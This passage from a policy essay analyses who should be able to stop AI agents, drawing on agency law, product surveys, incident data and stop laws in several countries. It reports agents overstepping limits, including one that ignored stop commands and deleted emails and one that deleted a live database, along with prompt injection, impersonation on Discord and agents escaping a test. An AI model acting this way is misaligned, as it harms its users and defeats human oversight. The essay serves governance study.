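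But the Department wanted an assurance that nobody else would stop its systems. Nobody disputed that it could stop them itself. The dispute is therefore a reason to limit the provider's right to cut customers off, perhaps through narrower grounds or longer notice, and a reason for a business to keep a second supplier. It is a weak reason to remove the provider's stop altogether, particularly for customers who are careless or could do serious harm.

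The Department's position also shows how dependence can weaken a customer's own ability to stop an agent. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* gives an estimate of at least three months to remove Claude from Pentagon systems. Staff would have to change how they fed data into the models, then check that the replacements worked as the military expected. A deployer can disable one agent in minutes, but it may take a long time to decide to do so if it has no other way to do the work.

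### Where the deployer's judgment fails

A deployer such as the accounting firm can test an agent before using it and read the logs afterwards, but it can't look inside the model to learn why the agent chose the wrong bank account, or see whether the same thing is happening at fifty other firms. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable". Changing supplier wouldn't help much, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

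The business's limited understanding of the model is less of a problem for stopping an agent than for restarting it. A clerk can freeze a payment without understanding language models. But somebody at the firm then has to decide whether the agent is safe to switch back on, and without the provider's help that person will mostly be guessing.

Money is a more serious difficulty. When the invoice agent stops, the provider loses its fee for some requests, while the firm loses the agent's work. Its staff may not have time to pay two hundred invoices by hand, and clients will complain about late payments long before they hear about any danger. The firm therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence, and that reason gets stronger as the stop affects more of its work. It can easily hold one payment, but it is likely to delay shutting down every client's agent at the end of the month because of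 a suspicion. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend their use in some circumstances, which may help to overcome this reluctance.

The firm may also not want to notice a problem. In ServiceNow's demonstration, the hidden instruction cut the price of shipping to $1, and any company would want to stop that at once because it would lose money on every parcel. If the instruction had added a dollar to each order instead, the company might have taken much longer to find it. This could happen even if everyone there were honest, because people look harder for errors that cost them money than for errors that bring it in.

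Some deployers are also dishonest. The spies who used Claude Code could have stopped their agents at any time. Anthropic says it has also cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. The company made this claim in a statement defending its record on national security, but if the figure is right, it is better evidence than the research pauses that a provider will sometimes turn away a large customer.

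The accounting firm could be dishonest too. If one of its partners has set up the invoice agent to skim a little from each client's account, the firm's knowledge of the task doesn't protect the baker. She would need the bank or the provider to step in, or a way to stop the agent herself.

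## The case for the end user

Suppose a baker's accounting firm uses an AI agent to pay her suppliers, and the agent sends her flour money to a stranger. The firm may compensate her eventually, but until then the money is gone from her account and she can't buy flour. She also knows things that neither the firm nor the model provider does, such as whether she ordered forty sacks or four.

The baker's stop should also disrupt fewer people than a suspended account or a server shutdown would. If she wrongly stops her own agent, her supplier waits a little longer for his money and the firm's other clients notice nothing. Since she bears most of the harm whether she stops the agent needlessly or fails to stop it when she should, there's little reason to make her ask anyone's permission.

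The same goes for people who use agents at home. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card. The order looked ordinary to the shop, and only the journalist could say for certain that he had wanted a list of prices.

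### Withdrawing a delegation

A person who asks someone else to do a job can normally change her mind. US law has a rule for this, using "agent" in the older sense of a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the "principal". Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of the law that US courts apply, lets a principal revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

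The accounting firm is already the baker's agent, so she can use this rule without anyone deciding whether software can be an agent in law. Even if she had agreed to let the firm control her payments for a year, she could withdraw that control partway through, though she might owe the firm damages for breaking the contract. The main exception is a power that secures a debt or some other duty, which the principal usually can't revoke alone.

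The rule fits less neatly if she runs the AI agent herself. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an official comment on the Restatement, under which a principal keeps the ability, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end its authority. Those powers would work quite well as a specification for a stop button. But Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and have engineers prevent those harms through the interfaces that connect a program to outside services. They don't want courts to apply agency law to software directly, because incentives and penalties that work on people don't work on programs.

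Kolt (2026) also warns that monitoring may fail when agents work very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions. A principal who can't follow what her agent is doing won't know when to revoke its authority.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes a passage of agency law that treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, an AI agent is a tool that its user can stop using. It has no authority for her to revoke, and she can give authority only to the company behind it.

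A US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took a similar view of the facts in August 2026. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon had won a court order against it after withdrawing permission. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. On the evidence before the court, the agent worked through the browser on the user's own computer, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the agent's help.

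The case concerned a computer-hacking statute, not stop buttons, but it strengthens the user's claim because a person ought to be able to end visits that the law treats as her own. It also makes her responsible for more. The court left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as the visitor, which matters because many agents now run on the provider's machines.

In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law has no good way to deal with the companies that develop AI agents. Lee calls them shadow principals because they have a persistent and mostly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly works for its user. This seriously weakens the analogy with a human agent, because the baker can withdraw her own instructions but not the developer's.

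Even an undisputed revocation may leave the user bound by the agent's later actions. Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the agent still acts for the principal. If the baker tells the firm on Saturday to stop the agent and it orders more flour on Sunday, she may still have to pay a supplier who didn't know about the revocation.

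This problem arose in the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879), where a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he remained liable to a trader who didn't know about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case and points out that an AI agent can deal with too many parties too quickly for ordinary notices to keep up. It proposes a network that would send each revocation to the other parties' systems, which would then refuse the agent's credential and record the time. Without such a network, the baker has to call the supplier and the bank as well as the firm.

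### Agents that answer to their users

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, was an early argument for letting users stop agents. Desai and Riedl cite an example from that paper in which someone asks an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a ticket to Japan. Nobody would think to forbid this in advance, which is a good reason to let the user step in afterwards.

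Other writers want to change whom the agent works for. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect big technology companies to offer agents that steer users' purchases and collect their data. They prefer "agent advocates", which act only for the user and could run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

They also warn that an agent may learn so much about its user over the years that switching to another becomes very inconvenient. The user could easily stop such an agent for an afternoon, but leaving it for good would mean starting again with one that knows nothing about her.

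Since the model usually stays in a provider's cloud, a user who runs the agent program at home still depends on that provider. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, which is a much bigger project than adding a stop button.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues more modestly that a user should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it uses. It also argues that permission should be specific to a task, so the baker could let an agent read her bank statements but not make payments. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), websites shouldn't treat an agent as a separate visitor as long as it stays within what the user has authorised and the limits that apply to her. If the agent's access comes from the user's permission, that access should end when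 she withdraws permission.

Some practical guidance recommends a stop button but doesn't make clear who should hold it. A commentary in Tech Policy Press recommends a kill switch, spending budgets and clear notices to the user for agents that can compare, book and pay in one go. A security checklist, myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, calls for a way for "authorized users or operators" to halt an agent immediately. Because of the "or", a business could presumably comply by giving the button only to its own staff. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't give consumers their own right to stop an agent either.

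### What current products offer

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They found these controls, some of which overlap:

| What the public documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no stop option | 4 |
| No easy way to step in before the agent finishes | 5 |
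| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Confirmation before sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Confirmation only before high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and some demos, and ran no experiments on the agents. Their count of twenty therefore covers agents with a documented stop, and doesn't show how many of those stops work well. An agent without a documented stop may still have one.

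The four products without a documented stop are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, and all but the first are business platforms. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or to withdraw the agent from use. This undermines one of the best arguments for giving the end user the stop button, because stopping an agent on such a platform affects other people's work.

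Products also differ in when they ask for approval. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Comet acts on a request without pausing for approval. A writer in The Next Web found documentation of both a working checkout and a clear pause before it for only three agents, though the count depends heavily on which products the writer looked at.

An agent that starts on a schedule or when an email arrives needs another kind of control, because its user may not be there when it begins. Two small products added one in March 2026. Relevance AI's *Pause Agent Triggers* (2026) describes a button that pauses all of an agent's triggers, and separate switches for each. Dovetail's *Pause and resume Agents* (2026) describes a similar option for scheduled agents. Both products let users pause an agent without deleting it or losing its settings. Pausing a schedule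 prevents the next run from starting, but it may not end a run already under way.

**Closing the tab.** Many people would probably try to stop an agent by closing its window. Whether this works depends mainly on where the agent program runs:

- ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The user's browser tab is only a view of it, so closing the tab or switching off a phone doesn't switch off that computer. The run may well continue unless OpenAI has designed it to end.
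- Comet's agent, as the Ninth Circuit described it, acts through the browser on the user's computer. Shutting down the computer should therefore cut it off from the websites it's using.
- Switching off the computer stops Claude Code, because the program runs there. If only the internet connection drops, a command that has already started may still finish.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw, an agent program, began deleting the Gmail inbox of a director at Meta who worked on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program there, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Switching off the phone wouldn't have helped, because the program was running on the computer.

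Few users are likely to know more about controlling AI than she did. Her problem was probably that software can handle a typed message differently from a stop button. Pressing Escape in Claude Code acts on the program, whereas a typed "stop" may only reach the model as another message. A developer can write the program to halt as soon as a user types the word, but the user can't tell from the chat box whether it will.

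Limits that a user types in advance have the same weakness. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted the company's live database anyway. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, whereas it can't cross a real boundary.

In these incidents, people who regained control usually did so by another route, such as a second device or an administrator. In one case, police entered a German man's flat and unplugged his Alexa because it was playing loud music at 2 am while he was out.

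The study covers 695 publicly reported incidents. In 42 of them, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. In 60, which may include some of those 42, people could see the problem but had no real chance to prevent its immediate effect, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. A better stop button would help little in most of these 60 cases. Public reports don't show how common either failure is in ordinary use.

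### How people use the controls

The best figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the use of Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and watch for trouble. This is plausible, and it lends some support to giving users the stop button.

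These interruptions mostly show people steering their work, though, rather than making emergency stops. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage.

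The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Most were presumably programmers sitting at a screen, whereas the baker is in her kitchen and has never opened the program that pays her bills.

Even programmers may not watch an agent's longest turns closely. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These pauses suit an absent user, since an agent waiting for an answer usually does little harm. But they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which it may fail to do if it has been deceived, for example by a fake invoice.

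Asking users to approve every step can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Users can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to set up, or switch off every prompt, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

Users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Someone who approves about thirteen requests for every one they reject will find it hard to stay alert. The figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading, though, because perhaps 93% of the requests should be approved.

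Asking users for approval less often may help. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that's roughly right, a product could ask only before irreversible actions and interrupt the user less than once in a hundred actions. However, Claude made the estimate itself. Almost half the sample was also software work, so the share would be much higher for an agent that pays bills. For the baker, asking only when a payment goes to a new bank account might make more sense. She would see a handful of prompts a year and might read them.

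### Who gets the blame

A person with a stop button can also get the blame for not pressing it. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell on an escalator at a subway station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. Those riders could see the danger and needed nobody's permission to act, whereas a baker using an AI agent would have to spot one wrong payment on a phone she isn't looking at.

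People also stop supervising a machine that nearly always works. Wang and colleagues describe the death of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. They see this as a habit that formed while the system performed as expected. An end user might form a similar habit after an agent handles a hundred invoices correctly.

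The law could make this worse for users. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person may be liable to someone who acted on the mistaken belief that she had authorised a deal, if she knew about the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A company might argue that the user knew from its live log what the agent was doing, and that pressing its stop button was the reasonable step. That argument becomes easier to make as a product gains more controls.

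Blaming the user for damage done by an agent would often be unfair. Wang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same nine-second database deletion that ServiceNow's chief executive talked about. The agent used a token meant for managing web domains that also, without any warning, allowed it to destroy live data. The user had no obvious reason to suspect the token was dangerous.

Wang and colleagues argue that when a failure comes from limits on what a person could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the agent. This seems right. Before anyone blames the baker for not stopping a payment, they should have to show that she could have noticed it in time and that her control would have worked. Otherwise the accounting firm could add a stop button to its app, no longer check the payments itself and hold her responsible for the ones she missed.

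## The case for dividing the power and letting the state order a stop

The model provider, the accounting firm and the baker each know something about the invoice agent that the others can't see. Perez argues that the law should require everyone who controls part of an agent to be able to stop that part, rather than choose one of them to hold the stop button. Under this proposal, a public authority could also order them to stop their parts when the danger is serious enough.

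Most of the controls exist already, but no law obliges the firms behind an agent to help each other stop it.

### Perez's proposal

Under the proposal, whoever controls a halt site would have a duty to maintain a way to interrupt an agent there, and to use it when ordered. For the invoice agent, that would include the model provider, the accounting firm and the company that rents out the server. The companies that control the processors and the power supply might have the same duty, though it seems unlikely that anyone would cut the power over a problem this small.

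These parties would also need a stop plan before the agent starts work, and the plan would bind everyone whose help the stop requires. Perez doesn't give a sample, but a plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

1. The baker or any clerk at the firm can call a stop, and the program then holds every payment it hasn't sent.
2. The firm tells the bank, which checks that the call is genuine and refuses the agent's credential.
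3. If the program keeps sending requests to the model, the provider blocks the API key that belongs to this agent.
4. The firm saves the logs and then shuts down the server.
5. A partner who didn't set up the agent decides whether to restart it, after asking the provider what went wrong.

The order of the steps in a stop matters because if the firm shut down the server first, it might lose the record of which payments the agent had already requested. Perez found no law that specifies this order. Only one law Perez found, a Chinese rule for human-like chatbots, requires a provider to keep the records when it stops a service.

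Getting everyone to sign would be hard. A small accounting firm has to accept the standard terms of a bank or a large AI company. The duty would probably work only if the law put the main parts of the plan into those terms.

For serious and imminent harm, Perez would let the public agency that oversees the system order a stop. The order would go to the firms that run the agent's machines or carry its traffic, such as computing providers, companies that host models and the gateways between an agent and its tools. It would have to:

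- identify the activity to stop, and disturb other users as little as possible;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it's necessary;
- set the conditions for restarting, and say who can certify that the agent meets them.

Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. The expiry date may be the most useful of these safeguards. Without an expiry date, a firm has to persuade the agency to let its agent run again, and an agency that gains nothing from a restart can delay. Restart conditions would also help, because the accounting firm would not have to guess what a restart requires. According to Perez, no law in force specifies who may approve a return to service, or on what evidence.

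The proposal also assumes that some stops will fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would need a manual stop that anyone in the room could use without a password. The law could also delay some irreversible actions, for example by having a bank hold a transfer before it settles. This seems particularly useful for the baker, because if the bank waited an hour before paying an account she had never used, a slow stop would work almost as well as a fast one.

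### Stops that outsiders could use

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes an engineering approach to the same problem. It proposes shared systems outside the agent that shape what it can do, much as traffic lights make roads safer without making anyone a better driver.

One of these is an agent channel, an online service's separate entrance for agents. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a bank could close that entrance while its human customers logged in as usual. The bank can already refuse one agent's credential, but with a separate channel it could stop every agent at once without identifying each one.

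The channel helps only if agents use it. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with simpler pages and looser limits on the number of requests. They warned in 2025 that time might be short, because agents would soon be able to use websites built for people. The warning looks right, since Perplexity's shopping agent already uses Amazon through an ordinary browser.

Chan and colleagues also describe an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that flags risky actions with a way for the user, a manager or a trusted automated system to step in. They expect demand for this layer because it makes agents more usable, but they suspect that AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict activities that make the company money, such as purchases.

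Oversight layers and ways to undo an agent's actions are useful even if only a few firms adopt them, but agent IDs do little until other services recognise them. Chan and colleagues rely mostly on market incentives to spread these tools and don't propose a legal duty to build them. Perez proposes that duty but says less about the engineering, so the two proposals fit together quite well.

### Seven instruments out of forty

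Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The figure somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and another twelve are international documents, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which couldn't bind anyone. Without those, the count is seven out of fifteen. The survey also leaves out laws about activities that happen to involve AI. Texas, for example, can suspend a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe. An agent that pays bills may be subject to banking rules that protect the baker better than any AI law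 does.

However, only three of the seven instruments provide for stopping an AI system in operation: the EU's act, the older Korean one and Vietnam's. The EU's act requires a stop button, but no public authority can use it. The other four instruments work by suspending a service, blocking content or revoking a licence. No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on.

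### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the most detailed attempt to fill this gap is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security make rules requiring certain companies to be able to:

- stop a model from producing output, which the bill calls stopping "inference";
- end users' access to the technology;
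- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The power to suspend a pattern of use could be valuable for agents, because a provider might block every agent that had received a certain fraudulent invoice and leave the rest running. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or switching its users to an earlier version.

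The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price for cloud computing. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. To be covered, a company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions annually.

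Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year from customer-service agents that run on another firm's model. The bill may well cover the company, although it has never trained a model. It would then need to be able to stop inference on servers it doesn't own, which in practice might mean cutting off its own requests. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), mentions only developers, so some of these companies may not realise the bill could apply to them. The accounting firm is far too small to be covered, and an order would reach its agent only through the model provider.

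#### Which incidents count

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of these events outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
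- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last definition is very broad. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, it is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody at the firm intended. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary act over the theft of a few sacks of flour. The order would have to be proportionate, so it couldn't reasonably shut down a whole model for that, but the bill leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgment.

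In other ways the definition may be too narrow. The incident must already have occurred, whereas Perez would allow an order to prevent imminent harm. Congressman Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events, the attack on Hugging Face and the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, yet it may not clearly cover either. The attack began in a structured test, and lawyers could argue about whether the test ended when the agents escaped. In June, the government pointed to a way around a model's safeguards, which isn't obviously a covered incident if nobody has used it to do harm.

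#### What follows an order

Once the Secretary has consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and issued an order, the process would run as follows:

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data.
2. It notifies each operator and user, as far as practicable, and tells them how the order might affect them.
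3. It confirms that it has complied, and the Secretary verifies this, for example through an audit or inspection.
4. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

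Only the company that received the order can use this appeal process. The accounting firm could lose its agent for a week before the Secretary has to answer, and the bill gives it no say. It should at least get a notice, but the baker may not, since the provider probably doesn't know she exists.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology. The largest providers could hold out for longer. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Officials would have no switch of their own, but the audits and fines should make refusal unattractive.

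Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and Congress hadn't passed it by Perez's October survey. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

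### California, Korea, Vietnam and Britain

Other governments have tried quite different designs:

| Law or proposal | Who can order a stop | Whom the order binds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large companies that offer a costly AI system, or perhaps a product containing one | After a covered incident |
| S.B. 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | No public authority | Nobody, though developers and some operators of computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability | On conditions the developer set in advance |
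| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (South Korea, in force) | Head of any central government agency | Anyone who develops or uses the technology, or provides services with it | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence (Vietnam, in force) | The responsible state agency | Presumably the developer or provider | After a serious incident |
| Amendment NC12 (UK proposal) | Secretary of State | Data centre operators | When a compromised computer system poses a catastrophic risk |

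S.B. 1047 defined a shutdown broadly, to cover the training of a model, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Perez credits it as the first proposal to recognise that a stop can do harm, since developers would have had to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But the bill left the decision to order a shutdown with the developer.

Korea's emergency shutdown power applies to the widest range of people. An agency head can send a shutdown request even to someone who only uses the technology, such as the accounting firm, which would have to comply unless it had good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that firms build a shutdown function, so an agency could send a request to a firm that was never required to have one. A separate Korean act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop violating its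 safety duties, but only after an investigation, which is too slow for an emergency.

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help. The state agency can also require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the agency can act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for an incident. That power lasts only for a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

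Britain's proposal is the only one of the five that directly targets data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with support from several parties. It would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system in one. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular drills and complete a review before reopening. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The amendment would cover the servers and power supplies that no existing law covers, and it includes several of the safeguards Perez wants. But shutting down a data centre could cut off thousands of customers unconnected to the emergency.

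The House of Commons debated the amendment, along with many others, on 16 June. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September members of the House of Lords called for similar emergency powers. The government rejected the idea within days. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere.

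That is a good argument against relying on a national switch to contain a model that anyone abroad can still run, but it's weaker when the danger comes from particular machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a global shutdown would be almost impossible, but that a local one is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. If the agent attacking a British hospital ran in a British data centre, shutting it down might well end the attack.

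### Impostors

If five parties can stop an agent, a criminal can try to impersonate any of them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on the chat service Discord in which an agent shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name. The same trick failed in the channel where the two had already been talking, because there the agent checked the permanent user ID behind the name.

The impostor then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation or the warnings it had recorded about the impostor. It therefore accepted the name and followed the impostor's instructions.

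*Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would help, but the agent would still decide whether an order is genuine. Perez would have separate software verify who sent the order and whether that person may give it. The agent would not decide whether to obey and would have no access to the mechanism that enforces the stop.

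Even a separate system can have weak points. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could steal agent IDs or use them to find agents worth attacking. Sobel's amendment would require secure channels for the government's orders, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no rule on how a company should check that an order came from the Secretary.

Limiting what a stop command can do would also help. The impostor on Discord did the most damage by deleting files and taking over the administrator's powers, neither of which anyone needs to stop an agent. If the baker's stop button could only pause payments, a thief who stole her phone could delay a flour order but couldn't take control of the agent. The bank and the firm could then accept a request to pause after a quick check, and demand much stronger proof before shutting down a server or restarting the agent.

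### Waiting for someone else

Dividing the power can also mean that nobody uses it. The riders who passed the trapped man on the Boston escalator could all have pressed the stop button. With an AI agent, the provider may notice an odd pattern on a Saturday night and assume the accounting firms know about it. The only clerk on duty at one firm may trust the bank to catch any fraud, and the bank may let the payment through because the credential is valid.

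Firms also have a financial reason to wait for one another to act. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy, because a shutdown disrupts a firm's operations and hurts its competitive position. A firm that waits for another to act first can avoid both.

Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, a self-spreading malicious program that appeared in November 2008. Containing it took voluntary cooperation between antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The case shows that separate firms can coordinate without a law, but any of them could have withdrawn.

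A stop plan could deal with much of this by naming who acts first and setting a deadline. For instance, if the accounting firm hasn't answered the bank within ten minutes, the bank suspends the credential. OpenAI similarly requires staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. Public authorities need such a rule too. In Korea, the head of any central agency can request a shutdown, but there is no rule for deciding which of them should.

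Giving every stop power to a single agency would make clear who has to act, but Perez points out that the agency would have to stay in contact with every halt site, put the interventions in the right order and confirm that each had worked. The agency could easily become the slowest part of the system.

### Misuse by a government

A government could use a stop power to punish a company it dislikes. This worry is plausible because a court in California ruled that the US government had retaliated against Anthropic. A shutdown order would also hurt a company much faster than a ban on government contracts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, such orders would be reviewed by the D.C. Circuit, which upheld a separate government designation of Anthropic.

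The bill's safeguards have gaps. The official who issued the order hears the first appeal and can reject it by doing nothing. The bill doesn't say when an order expires or what a company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary would have to report to Congress but would have no deadline. Sobel's amendment is stricter on this point and also allows for compensation.

Other countries also have reason to worry, because if Washington can order a model provider to stop, it can stop a British accounting firm's agent. In the June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. She asked how the government would protect its digital services from decisions by foreign companies and states.

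Britain may also be seeking powers over AI companies abroad. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises what appears to be the same clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection is much milder than a shutdown, but the criticism shows that a safety power can quickly raise questions about its limits.

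Governments can still stop AI systems without a stop law. The US government had no such law in June 2026, so it used export controls. It published neither the order nor a specific security finding. Anthropic objected to the decision but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A law that requires reasons, an end date and an independent review would give the company, and the businesses that depend on it, requirements they could hold the government to.

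## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a stop button or something similar for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The baker's invoice-paying agent probably isn't high-risk, so the requirement wouldn't cover it. Nobody has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirement until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for the others.

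An agent that screens job applicants is a better example because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. Suppose a hotel chain buys one from a recruitment software company, which wrote the agent program and sells it under its own name. The model runs in another company's cloud. The agent reads applications, ranks them, invites the best applicants to interviews and sends the rest a rejection.

The software company is therefore the system provider (the Act calls it the "provider"), and the hotel chain is the deployer. The applicants aren't end users, because the agent makes decisions about them and doesn't act on their behalf.

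### The wording

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they're in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring agent that rejects applicants because of their age clearly threatens a fundamental right, but the main risk from an agent that pays the wrong flour supplier is financial, which the article doesn't list.

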